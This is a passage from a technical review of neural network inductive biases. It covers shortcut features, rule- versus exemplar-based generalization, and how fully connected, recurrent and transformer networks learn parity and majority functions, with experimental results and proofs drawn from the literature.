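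The researchers compared each network with a statistically optimal classifier, since some use of the shortcut was justified. Networks with ReLU or tanh neurons relied on the shortcut too much, and deeper networks more so. When it was amplified enough, they relied on it more than on the core feature, even when it was less predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias. The categories overlapped, so there was a single best linear rule, and a fully trained linear model can offset any amplification of a feature by giving it a smaller weight.

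Hermann and colleagues derived a formula for the trade-off in very wide ReLU networks. A network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ, the distance in standard deviations from the category's average to the boundary. A predictivity of 0.90 corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 0.85 to 1.04, so the less predictive feature has the greater influence once its amplification is 1.24 times as large as the other's. The formula relies on several approximations and predicts only which feature the network prefers, not how strongly.

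Predictivity and availability are harder to separate outside such controlled data. When *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how well a shortcut predicted the label, the shortcut's measured availability rose with its predictivity.

The amount of data also affects which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as choosing the shortest description, counting the bits needed to state a rule and the bits needed to specify the labels given that rule. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and half an extra bit per example to specify the labels, while a reliable rule takes 1,000 bits to state and no extra bits per example. The shortcut gives the shorter total description for fewer than 1,800 examples, and the reliable rule does for more than 1,800.

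They tested this on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. As the training set grew, networks shifted from relying mostly on colour to mostly on shape or, in another version, from shape to watermarks that they had to memorize. The shifts happened near the predicted sizes, with a correlation of 0.98 between prediction and result, but they were gradual, and networks used a blend of both features near the changeover. The theory doesn't explain why one feature is harder than another, because it measures a feature's complexity by how much data a network needs to learn it.

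### Following a rule or resembling examples

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) separates the question of which feature a learner finds easier (*feature-level bias*) from the question of how many features it uses once it has learned them. A *rule-based* learner uses as few as it needs, while an *exemplar-based* learner compares a new object with the training examples on all their features.

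In their illustration, colour determines whether an object is a "dax" (green) or a "fep" (purple), and the test object is always a green circle. The training objects differ between three conditions:

| Condition | Daxes | Feps | What the learner must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamonds | purple circles | choose between colour and shape |
| Zero shot | green diamonds | purple diamonds | apply colour to a new shape |
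| Partial exposure | green diamonds | purple diamonds and purple circles | apply colour to a shape seen only in feps |

Cue conflict measures feature-level bias, and comparing the other two conditions measures exemplar bias. Colour predicts every label in both of these conditions, so a rule-based learner should call the green circle a dax in both. With partial exposure, however, shape also predicts the label for 75% of the training objects if the two kinds of fep are equally common. Shape adds no information beyond colour, but an exemplar-based learner still uses it and becomes less likely to answer "dax".

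Dasgupta and colleagues applied this design to film reviews. The network had to judge whether a review was positive or negative, and the irrelevant feature was whether it contained the word "film". When no training review contained the word, the network classified 84% of the test reviews correctly. When the word appeared in half the reviews of one kind and none of the other, accuracy on the missing combination fell to 30%. Accuracy in the cue conflict condition was 20%, so the word was also much easier to learn than the sentiment.

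That alone could explain the drop in accuracy, so the researchers also trained image classifiers on several pairs of facial features. Accuracy was never significantly better with partial exposure than in the zero-shot condition, and an exemplar bias remained even after they accounted for differences in how easy the features were. For example, a network that learned to identify men without seeing any blond men classified 60% of them correctly. Removing blond women from the training data as well raised this to 75%. Including blond women had made hair colour predictive of gender, so the network used it even though it didn't need to.

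In a simpler test, a linear classifier received the two features and their product as inputs. It showed a clear exemplar bias when its weights were not penalized. Penalizing squared weights reduced the bias, and penalizing absolute weights eliminated it. Small ReLU networks fell between purely rule-based and purely exemplar-based models. Widening them increased their exemplar bias, but width and depth made no difference to the bias of the larger image classifiers.

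### Five weak features and one strong one

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) tested what happens when there are many easy, weak features and one hard, strong one. Each input contained six blocks of bits, and each block encoded one feature as the parity of half its bits, rounded up. Five features were weak, with a predictivity of 0.6 and blocks of two, four or six bits. The sixth feature always matched the label, and its block ranged from two to 14 bits.

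Adding up the five weak features gives the right answer at most 68% of the time, so a network has to use the strong one to do well. Paren trained ordinary networks and transformers on 8,000 examples for 100,000 steps. Both kinds fitted about 99.9% of the training examples, but when the weak features had four or six bits, they struggled to use the strong feature once its block had ten bits or more. They must have memorized many labels, because the weak features could not account for such a close fit.

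The easiest weak features did not hinder learning the most. With two-bit blocks, each weak feature is a single input bit, yet both kinds of network learned strong features of up to 12 bits and failed only at 14. One possible reason is that five two-bit blocks add only ten varying bits to the input, while five six-bit blocks add 30, which makes the relevant bits harder to find and the examples easier to memorize. When the strong feature was the only one in the input, both kinds of network learned it reliably at 16 bits from 8,000 examples. So the other blocks did hinder learning, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their weak evidence from the effect of the extra bits.

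When each training step used a fresh batch of examples, the ordinary networks improved in all conditions, while the transformers often did worse. More data therefore helped the ordinary networks use the strong feature, as it would in the ten-feature example, but availability still limited what they could learn.

### What "feature-count bias" can mean

Networks prefer rules that use few features, if "few" refers to the number of features a rule combines in a product with no useful smaller parts, as in parity.

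The same claim is wrong for rules such as majority, where a network can add up the evidence from many features. When several features are predictive and similarly available, gradient descent initially gives weight to all of them. It may later concentrate on one if the training data contain enough conflicts between the features, if the starting weights are small, or if a penalty on absolute weights discourages spreading weight across features.

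So a network can prefer one defining feature to the XOR of two others, yet still follow nine typical features when they conflict with the defining one. In both cases, it favors evidence that each feature provides on its own. To predict how many features a network will use, we therefore need to know whether the rule multiplies or adds them, and how predictive and available each one is.

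## How much does the architecture matter?

Most of the networks described so far were *fully connected*, meaning that every neuron receives every output of the layer before it. Recurrent networks and transformers process the features differently, but the statistical query bound applies to all three, because it depends on the number of candidate rules and not on the network. The architecture does affect which rules a network of a given size can represent and how much signal it gets from the data. These effects depend on whether all the features matter, as in full parity, or only a few, as in sparse parity.

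### Starting weights in fully connected networks

Shoshani and Shamir proved that full parity is hard for networks whose starting weights come from a normal distribution. *Learning High-Degree Parities* shows that if every starting weight is instead randomly +1 or −1, gradient descent can efficiently learn the parity of all the features, or of all but a few.

A likely reason is that neurons whose weights all have the same size compute a form of majority, which correlates with full parity. With 101 features, this correlation is about 0.08 in magnitude. With normally distributed weights, it is typically below 0.00001, according to Shoshani and Shamir's bound.

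*Learning High-Dimensional Parity Functions with Product Networks using Gradient Descent* (2026) changes both the neurons and the data. Its networks multiply values together, and its examples contain on average at most one present feature. With both changes, compact networks learn parities of many features efficiently. The inputs probably help a good deal, because skewed inputs also allowed Cornacchia and Mossel's ordinary network to identify the relevant features.

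### Keeping a running answer

A *recurrent network* reads the features one at a time and updates its *state*, a fixed set of numbers, after each one. To compute full parity, the state only has to store the parity of the features read so far. Each update is the XOR of the state and the next feature, so a small XOR network, reused at each step, is enough for any number of features. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) points out that flipping one feature reverses this state however long the input is. According to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024), recurrent networks also learn full parity easily.

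Keeping a running answer helps less with sparse parity, because the network still has to find out which features matter and skip the rest.

*State-space models* are recurrent networks with a simpler update, which lets computers process many features in parallel. If the state is a single number h, the update is

new h = a × h + b,

where a and b can depend on the current feature but not on h. To track parity, a has to be −1 when the feature is present and 1 when it is absent, with b = 0. The state then changes sign at every feature that is present.

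Some designs, including the original version of the widely used Mamba model, keep a between 0 and 1, so their state can't follow parity. Suppose every feature is present, so a and b stay the same. Each change in h is then a times the previous change, so h never reverses direction, while parity alternates at every step. With a = b = 1, h counts the features, but another part of the network still has to tell odd counts from even ones. The state can therefore store parity only if a can be negative or, when the state contains several numbers, if the update can reverse or swap them.

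The multiplier also has to be very close to −1. At −0.99, the state keeps the right sign but shrinks to 37% of its original size after 100 present features, and to 0.004% after 1,000. Ordinary recurrent networks avoid this because their neurons can restore the state to full size at every step.

### How attention dilutes a single feature

A *transformer* processes all the features together. Each feature has its own position, which holds a list of numbers encoding the feature's value and its place in the input. *Attention* passes information between positions. For each position, the network computes a score for every position it can draw on. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to average what the positions hold. Each such averaging operation is called a *head*. A layer has one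 or more heads, followed by a small fully connected network that processes each position separately. In the studies below, the answer comes from the last position.

An attention head that gives every position the same weight computes the average of n features coded +1 and −1. Flipping one feature changes this average by 2/n.

| Features | Change in the average from one flip | Inputs where one flip can change the majority | Inputs where one flip can change the parity |
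|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.095 | 34% | 100% |
| 101 | 0.020 | 16% | 100% |
| 1,001 | 0.002 | 5% | 100% |

As inputs get longer, the gaps between neighboring values of the average shrink. To compute parity, the rest of the network has to produce opposite outputs for every pair of neighboring values. To compute majority, it only has to separate values just above zero from values just below it, and the share of inputs this close to a tie falls as inputs get longer.

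Hahn proved that unequal weights don't remove the problem. If all the scores lie between −A and A, no position gets more than e^(2A)/(n − 1) of the weight. With scores between −1 and 1 and 1,000 features, that is 0.7%. Flipping one feature therefore changes every other position only slightly. It changes its own position a lot, but that position has little weight in the next layer. For fixed weights and any fixed number of layers, the flip changes the final output by an amount at most proportional to 1/n. The transformer may still give the right answer, but the probability it assigns to that answer falls towards 50% as the input gets longer.

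Transformers learn single-feature rules well, although this argument seems to apply equally to those rules. They can do so because attention scores can grow with the length of the input. To keep half the attention weight, a position needs a score only 6.9 higher than the rest when there are 1,000 others, and 13.8 higher when there are a million. Attention can therefore pick out a few features even in a very long input, but this doesn't help with full parity, because the answer depends on every position.

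### What transformers can represent

Dilution doesn't make full parity impossible. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a transformer that recognizes it with perfect accuracy. To keep its predictions confident, they used *layer normalization*, a standard step that shifts and rescales the numbers at each position to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This step can enlarge any difference between two numbers, however small, to full size.

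Their design has two layers. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that one layer is never enough for inputs of every length:

1. In a one-layer transformer, each position's contribution depends only on its own feature. Every number that a head outputs is therefore one weighted sum of the features divided by another.
2. The remaining computation has a fixed size, however long the input is. This means that the signs of a fixed number of polynomials, each of limited degree, determine the answer.
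3. A theorem that Daniel Kane published in 2014 limits the average sensitivity of any rule determined by the sign of such a polynomial. For n features, the limit is about √n, multiplied by a power of log n.
4. The average sensitivity of parity is n, so for long enough inputs no one-layer transformer can compute it, whatever its weights.

Majority has an average sensitivity of about 0.8√n, which almost reaches this limit, and one layer can compute it by averaging all the features equally. Like Minsky and Papert's perceptrons, a single layer of attention can therefore compute majority but not parity.

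Earlier constructions for parity relied on unusual components. Chiang and Cholak's transformer, for example, needs position information that changes with the length of the input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues designed a four-layer transformer that needs neither this nor layer normalization. It works like a lookup table in which odd positions are labeled −1 and even positions +1. If seven features are present, the transformer directs nearly all its attention to position 7, where the label −1 indicates an odd count.

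Most of the construction is needed to focus attention precisely enough on the right position. That position's score has to exceed all the others by an amount that grows as n⁶, and the numbers that encode the positions also grow as powers of n. Hahn's bound doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the scores stay within a fixed range. The attention is accurate only when few of the features are present, so the transformer first divides the features into a fixed number of groups, computes the parity of each group, and combines the results in the fourth layer. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved only that suitable weights exist, not that training can find them.

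### Why training rarely finds the weights

Layer normalization enlarges errors as well as signals. Suppose a position holds the pair (0.001, −0.001) for even inputs and (−0.001, 0.001) for odd ones. Normalization turns these into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are easy to tell apart. But suppose a slight error in one weight adds 0.01 to the first number. The pairs become (0.011, −0.001) and (0.009, 0.001), and normalization turns both into (1, −1), erasing the difference between even and odd inputs.

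Hahn and Rofin proved that every transformer of fixed size with bounded weights has this problem on sensitive rules. They measured a solution's *sharpness* as the average squared change in its output after a tiny random change to the weights. For very long inputs, sharpness is at least the rule's average sensitivity divided by the number of features, minus a term that is tiny for wide transformers. For parity, this minimum is close to 1, the squared change when an output of +1 or −1 falls to 0. For majority, the ratio approaches zero as the number of features grows, so the theorem does not require those solutions to be sharp.

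They then trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 features and kept the runs that succeeded. Parity solutions became sharper as the number of features increased. Majority solutions were orders of magnitude less sharp, and their sharpness hardly changed as features were added. On parity with 25 features, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. So transformers can learn full parity on short inputs, but they have to reach a very narrow minimum of the loss. When a transformer wrote out a running parity instead, each step depended on only two values, and sharpness stayed low even with about 300 features.

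The theorem was partly an attempt to explain older experiments. In 2023, Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues reported that transformers with random weights compute less sensitive rules than recurrent networks with random weights, and that transformers trained on some of the possible inputs tend to learn rules of low sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin reproduced the second finding with random rules on 10 features. Transformers trained on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 inputs learned rules that were less sensitive, across all inputs, than the targets. The effect was largest with the fewest examples. Hahn and Rofin then trained new transformers on the complete tables of the learned rules and the targets, and the solutions for the learned rules were less sharp.

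### Random transformers

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied how much of the space of possible weights sensitive rules occupy. They looked at inputs where no single flip changes the answer. Parity has no such inputs, while majority has a great many because most inputs are not close to a tie. For weights drawn at random from a bounded range, they proved that a transformer almost certainly has at least

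n^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

such inputs once the number of features, n, is large enough. Here D is how many numbers each position holds, and L is the number of layers. This isn't just because most rules have such inputs, since a rule with random labels has none about 37% of the time.

Random weights therefore almost never compute parity on long inputs. But the theorem also applies to sparse parity, and even to the rule "copy the first feature", because every input has a feature that changes the answer when flipped. Kövér and colleagues call all these rules unlearnable for long enough inputs. Yet the transformers they trained on 10,000 examples with 100 features each learned the first-feature rule perfectly. The transformers also learned majority perfectly but failed on parity. Parities of 5 to 50 of the 100 features gave similar results to full parity.

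The theorem doesn't predict the difference between parity and the first-feature rule because it describes only very long inputs. For a transformer with six layers and 512 numbers per position, the formula gives about n^37.6, which exceeds the total number of possible inputs until n reaches about 310. In practice, transformers add a small constant during normalization to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues proved that the only rules such a transformer can compute with fixed weights and a fixed margin of confidence on arbitrarily long inputs are "always yes" and "always no". That excludes majority too, so results about unlimited length are a poor guide to what transformers learn from 100 features.

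### Finding the relevant features with attention

Sparse parity should suit transformers better than fully connected networks, since attention can concentrate on a few positions. A fully connected network needs separate weights for every feature, while an attention head uses the same weights at every position. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025) proved in *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function* that the number of weights a fully connected network needs for k-sparse parity grows at least in proportion to n. A single attention head with far fewer weights can find the k relevant features efficiently.

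Attention still needs a signal indicating which features are relevant. *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) studies one head on two rules much simpler than parity, the AND and the OR of k features, where k is proportional to n. If the training data include intermediate results, a single step of gradient descent identifies the relevant features. If the data contain only the final answers, no method with a practical running time can train the same model, even with exponentially many examples. The final answers can be very uninformative because, if all inputs are equally likely, the AND of 50 features is true for only about one input in 10¹⁵.

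### Transformers and fully connected networks on sparse parity

Paren compared the two architectures before adding the weak features from the previous section. The target was the parity of half the input features. Both networks had three layers of the same width and trained for 10,000 steps with 256 examples per step. That is 320 passes through a training set of 8,000 examples, or 32 passes through one of 80,000.

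The fully connected network and the transformer both reliably learned the parity of 8 out of 16 features from 8,000 examples. With 80,000 examples, the fully connected network also learned the parity of 11 out of 22, but larger training sets made the transformer worse. When every training step used fresh examples, the transformer learned the parity of 4 out of 8 features, reached 79% accuracy on 5 out of 10, and did no better than guessing on 6 out of 12 and larger problems.

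In a second set of runs, Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the number of examples, so the transformer always made 320 passes over them. The table shows its accuracy on new examples.

| Training examples | 16 features, 10,000 steps | 18 features, 10,000 steps | 18 features, 320 passes | 20 features, 320 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 90% | 54% | 49% | 51% |
| 8,000 | 100% | 76% | 71% | 60% |
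| 24,000 | 100% | 55% | 61% | 50% |
| 80,000 | 74% | 50% | 100% | 70% |
| 240,000 | not reported | not reported | 100% | 100% |
| Fresh at every step | 50% | 50% | not applicable | not applicable |

With 18 features and 10,000 training steps, the transformer failed for different reasons at the two ends of the table. With 2,400 training examples, it got 99% of them right but only 54% of new ones, so it had memorized the training examples. With 80,000, it got only 51% right on the training set itself, so it had hardly learned anything yet.

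Training for more steps solved most of this problem. With 240,000 examples, the transformer learned the parity of 10 out of 20 features. Paren concludes that larger datasets still slow the transformer down when it learns a rule only partly. With 22 features, its accuracy on the training examples was 90% for 24,000 examples but 77% for 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. That comparison is ambiguous because a smaller training set is easier to memorize. On new examples, the transformer trained on the larger set did better (70% compared with 60%). The drop from 71% to 61% in the table is more direct evidence of a slowdown, but it is small. With 8,000 examples, the two step limits are identical, so the difference between 76% and 71% in that row is presumably due to chance.

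Fresh examples contain more information about the rule than repeated ones, so it is odd that they are ever worse for learning. Kim and Suzuki's proof that averages reveal almost nothing about the target gives a weaker guarantee for small samples, where different parities correlate slightly by chance. This doesn't prove that small samples make learning easier, but Paren cites a 2026 study by Jingwen Liu and colleagues that attributes faster learning on small, repeated datasets partly to chance patterns in the sample. Such patterns can also be useful as a first stage of training. With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the best of three schedules that Paren tried used only a tenth of the examples for the first 90% of training.

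The comparison between architectures is unequal. At the same width, the transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the fully connected network. But its size can't explain its failures. With fresh examples, a fully connected network with 2,000 weights learned the parity of 9 out of 18 features, while a transformer with 40,000 weights struggled with 4 out of 8. The transformer also had a lower learning rate, which could have slowed its learning, but tripling the rate didn't change the overall pattern.

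These results don't contradict Han and Ghoshdastidar's theorem, which describes how the required number of weights grows when n is much larger than k. In Paren's experiments, k is half of n, so there are few irrelevant features for attention to ignore. Paren suggests that attention may find the relevant features quickly only when the slopes are clear enough, and that more varied data make the slopes noisier. Nobody has tested this explanation on these networks.

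### When the rule is not always right

Transformers did better than the fully connected network when the parity matched the label in only 60% to 90% of the training examples. The fully connected network often memorized the exceptions and then failed on new examples, while the transformer tended to learn the parity and ignore the exceptions. Averaged over all the training sets, the transformer's accuracy depended less on how reliable the rule was and more on how many features it involved. The transformer was trained with weight decay and *dropout*, which randomly switches off neurons. Both discourage memorizing, and the fully connected network had neither, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from attention.

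In a harder test, the input contained five parities. The shortest used 4 bits and had a predictivity of 60%, and the longest used 12 bits and always matched the label. Networks could classify some examples correctly only by using the longer parities or by memorizing the examples. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer reached about 78% accuracy, far more than any fully connected network. With more data, fully connected networks overtook the transformers and needed roughly a tenth as much computation, measured as weights multiplied by training steps. No network came close to 100% accuracy.

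Both architectures can still learn a highly sensitive rule when they have enough data. They learned the parity of 8 out of 16 features from 8,000 examples, which are only about an eighth of the possible inputs.

### Activation functions

The preference for simple rules also depends on the network's *activation function*, which converts the weighted total of a neuron's inputs into its output. In 2024, Damien Teney and colleagues found that ReLU, the most common choice, is critical to this preference in typical networks. A different function can make parity easy to represent. If a neuron has a weight of π on every feature, coded as 1 or 0, and outputs the cosine of its total, its output is +1 when the number of 1s is even and −1 when it is odd. One such neuron represents full parity for any number of features, although gradient descent would still have to find its weights.

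In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues searched automatically for better activation functions. They represented each function as a chain of about 50 straight segments. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve the network's accuracy on data it had not trained on. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between pairs of training examples.

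Learned activation functions hardly improved on ReLU for four standard image classification datasets. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth version that closely resembles GeLU, another common choice. But learned functions clearly helped when the network had to output the category's number as a single quantity instead of choosing among ten categories. This task requires the output to change more sharply between similar images. A handwritten 3 can look much like an 8, for instance, but their outputs have to differ by five. On this task the more accurate networks also computed more complex functions, while in ordinary classification complexity and accuracy were not clearly related.

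Learned activation functions also helped with tables of data such as dates, categories and amounts, where a small change in one entry can change the answer abruptly. On 16 such datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, but learned functions closed the gap. Giving each input its own function worked even better. On artificial algorithmic tasks, a learned function could eliminate grokking, and in images with several predictive features, the choice of function affected which features the network relied on. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and relatively simple functions were the most accurate on a table of credit card defaults.

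## What do networks do on inputs unlike the training data?

Teney and colleagues judged their activation functions by accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training examples. Inputs of a kind that was rare or absent in training are called *out of distribution*. On these inputs, two rules that agree on the training data can give opposite answers, as in the example with one defining feature and nine typical ones.

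### The missing corner of XOR

The smallest case is a network that trains on three rows of the XOR table and never sees both features present.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | In training? | XOR | 1 + x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | no | −1 | +3 |

The linear rule in the last column fits all three training examples exactly. On the missing row it outputs 3, a strong yes, but the XOR answer is no. The signs of its four outputs match OR, the rule "at least one feature is present". The engineer Robert Damper ran this kind of simulation in the 1990s, and his networks always learned OR.

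Nothing in the three examples favors OR. The product of the two features, with its sign reversed, matches the label in all three, while each single feature matches it in only two. A learner that picked the most predictive pattern would therefore learn XOR. But a network has to build the product out of hidden neurons, whereas single features give gradient descent a slope to follow from the start. In a linear model that starts from zero, the first step raises the constant and both weights by the same amount, and all three changes push the output on the missing row towards yes, which is OR's answer.

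Damper was arguing with the philosopher Andy Clark and with Thornton, whose networks had failed on the missing case of four-feature parity. Clark and Thornton distinguished patterns visible in single features from patterns that a learner can find only after recoding its inputs. Parity was their purest example of the second kind, and they took the failures as evidence that standard methods can't find such patterns without help. Damper replied that parity is not a generalization problem. Three examples fit OR as well as they fit XOR, so the data could not have corrected a network that learned OR.

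Thornton had argued in 1995 that it is hard to call generalization impossible when a network has seen 15 cases out of 16. Damper's point still applies, because two rules fit those 15 cases. Another of Thornton's experiments supports Damper. It used 16 made-up facts, such as whether a person "consumes heat" or a computer "dislikes silicon", with true-or-false answers that followed a disguised parity rule. When each possible word had its own input, a network with two hidden neurons reliably gave the right answer for a fact left out of training, but the same coding didn't help with four-feature parity. A likely reason is that "heat" and "moisture" always led to the same answer, as did "electricity" and "silicon", so the training data always included a fact that matched the missing one except for one such swap and had the same answer. In parity, the cases most similar to the missing one all have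 the opposite label.

Damper was right that the examples don't determine the answer, so the experiment is a poor test of ability. But it is a good measurement of inductive bias, because his networks chose OR every time, and a learner with no preference would choose it about half the time.

### The rule of lowest degree

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general description of this bias, based on the *minimum-degree interpolator*. The candidates are all functions that fit the training inputs exactly, including functions with outputs other than +1 and −1, each written as a polynomial. The minimum-degree interpolator is the candidate with the least weight on products of the highest degree, with ties broken by the weight on the next degree down, and so on to degree zero. Exactly one function meets this definition.

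For the missing corner of XOR, this function is 1 + x₁ + x₂. It is simpler than OR, whose polynomial, (1 + x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)/2, contains a product.

More examples of the same kind don't help. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on the XOR problem with 13 irrelevant features added, using all 24,576 inputs outside the missing corner. The weight on the product fell almost to zero, and the transformer learned the linear rule.

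The bias can also give the wrong answer on majority. Suppose three people vote, and in the training data the first two never both vote no. Then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is always zero, so adding any multiple of it to a function changes nothing on the training inputs. Majority is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. Adding half of x₃(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) cancels the triple product and leaves

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2,

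which has degree 2. If the first two people now vote no and the third votes yes, this function gives +1. One vote has beaten two.

Abbe and colleagues proved that the bias exists in a *random features model*, a network whose hidden neurons keep their random starting weights while training adjusts only the output weights. A random neuron's output correlates very weakly with any long product of features, so building a product of k features from such neurons requires output weights whose squares sum to at least about nᵏ, where n is the number of features. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution that fits the training data with the smallest sum of squared output weights, so it replaces a long product with a shorter one wherever the shorter one also fits. The proof covers rules that depend on a few features out of very many, and it requires a suitable activation function. The bias is weaker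 with ReLU.

When one feature never changes during training, two kinds of linear network provably learn a low-degree function that fits the training data. The evidence that transformers do the same is experimental. Fully connected networks with four hidden layers learned a mixture of the low-degree function and the true one, and large learning rates can increase the true function's share.

The bias also requires irrelevant features in the input. Researchers trained a transformer to predict the parity of four features, one of which was always +1 in training. The transformer almost recovered the true rule when the input contained only those four features, but after the researchers added a few irrelevant ones, it learned the parity of the three relevant features that varied.

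Most of these experiments used transformers in which every position can use information from every other. Chatbots usually use *causal attention*, in which a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. With causal attention and no information about position, a transformer trained on x₀x₁ with x₀ held fixed gave the product a coefficient of 0.55, instead of the minimum-degree function's 0. For most other pairs of positions the coefficient was close to 0, and with position information it was never above 0.17. The rule is a reasonable first guess for models with causal attention, but it has exceptions that nobody has explained.

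### Shortcuts

In practice, a network more often could use either of two features that both work in training. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they controlled how complex each feature was. Each feature was a number. For a simple feature, members had values between 0.1 and 1 and non-members between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separated them. For a complex feature, members and non-members alternated across five bands of values, so separating them took four thresholds. As with parity, the answer reverses repeatedly as the value changes.

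Each example had one simple feature and 49 complex ones, and any one of the 50 was enough to determine the label. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values across the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature made the networks' accuracy fall to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features together had no effect on their answers and hardly any on their confidence. The result was the same with 249 complex features. Yet networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

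Four large image classifiers behaved the same way on pictures that showed a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. The classifiers relied only on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues then gave the complex features seven bands and made the simple feature less reliable, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while any complex feature could still give 100%. They tried six network sizes and searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. The best networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, and about 50% when the simple feature was shuffled. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training examples, so they must have memorized many of the examples that the simple feature got wrong instead of using a complex feature.

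Later work has narrowed the claim. In Shah and colleagues' data, the simple feature predicts the label for all or nearly all examples. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that when simple features identify only some subgroups, networks still use complex features for the rest, like a decision tree with several levels. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) replaces the hand-built features with a general definition and establishes the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

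### XOR with a shortcut

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a task in which the label is the XOR of two features among many, and a third feature matches the label in most examples.

A shortcut that is less predictive than a single reliable feature has to be larger to get the larger slope at the start. In the linear model of *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a shortcut that is right 90% of the time has to be more than 1.25 times as large as the reliable feature. When the label is the XOR of two features, the shortcut has no such minimum size, because neither feature correlates with the label on its own.

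LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the weights on the shortcut grow first, and exponentially fast. The network soon classifies examples that fit the shortcut confidently, so those examples produce shrinking slopes and the weights for XOR stay small. The theorem assumes that exceptions to the shortcut become very rare as the number of features grows. Under that assumption, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong, after training on about as many examples as Glasgow's network needed to learn XOR alone.

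LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR if exceptions stay at a fixed share of the data. It keeps the shortcut as well, using separate groups of neurons for the two. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) offers an explanation for such recoveries: once the shortcut works well, the examples that fit it contribute little to the slope, so the exceptions contribute relatively more.

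The share of exceptions affects how quickly a network that uses only the shortcut settles. With the usual classification loss, the size of its output stops growing when the exceptions push to shrink it as strongly as the other examples push to increase it. This happens at a size of about 2.2 if 10% of examples are exceptions, and about 6.9 if 0.1% are. Gradient descent approaches the larger value far more slowly.

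### Remedies for shortcuts

*Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) surveys the main approaches to reducing networks' reliance on shortcuts. Some researchers change the data, for instance by altering the style of images or showing rare combinations more often. Others train a second network, or an extra output, to capture the shortcut so that the main network does not rely on it. A third group trains a biased network and uses its mistakes to find exceptions to the shortcut.

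Many of these methods rely on assumptions about what a network has learned, and LaBonte and Muthukumar's results bear on two of these assumptions. Just Train Twice assumes that networks learn shortcuts faster than the true rule, as happened with XOR. Deep Feature Reweighting assumes that the network has learned both features and only weights them badly in its last layer. That seems to be true when exceptions are fairly common. When they are extremely rare, the network has hardly learned XOR, so a retrained last layer could make little use of it.

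Two standard ways to make networks more reliable failed in Shah and colleagues' tests. Averaging several independently trained networks didn't help, because they all relied on the same simple feature. Training on inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes didn't help either.

A more direct remedy is to suppress whatever the network learns first. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) describes a method that finds features available in the early layers and removes them so that later layers can learn harder ones. But the simple feature may be the right one, so the method adjusts the amount of suppression according to accuracy on other data, which must include cases where the shortcut fails.

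The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) states that no generic solution is known. It proposes removing from each training step the directions in which a layer's weights already amplify their inputs most. This was enough for a network to learn complex features on one difficult test, but whether it works for larger networks is unknown.

### Training on flipped features

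Training inputs can also differ from later ones because they contain errors. Peters and colleagues computed each label from a clean input, then flipped each feature with a fixed probability. The networks trained only on these noisy inputs, paired with the correct labels, and were then tested on clean inputs. The researchers compared transformers with LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, training each 300 times for every rule and flip rate.

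Transformers did well at computing the majority of five features out of 20 or 40, and of three out of 50. With only 2,000 examples, the median transformer came close to the best accuracy the noise allowed, and at moderate flip rates it beat the best of the 300 LSTMs. Parity of four features out of 20 was harder, and many runs failed even without noise. With flipped features, some transformers still learned the rule, while LSTMs almost never did.

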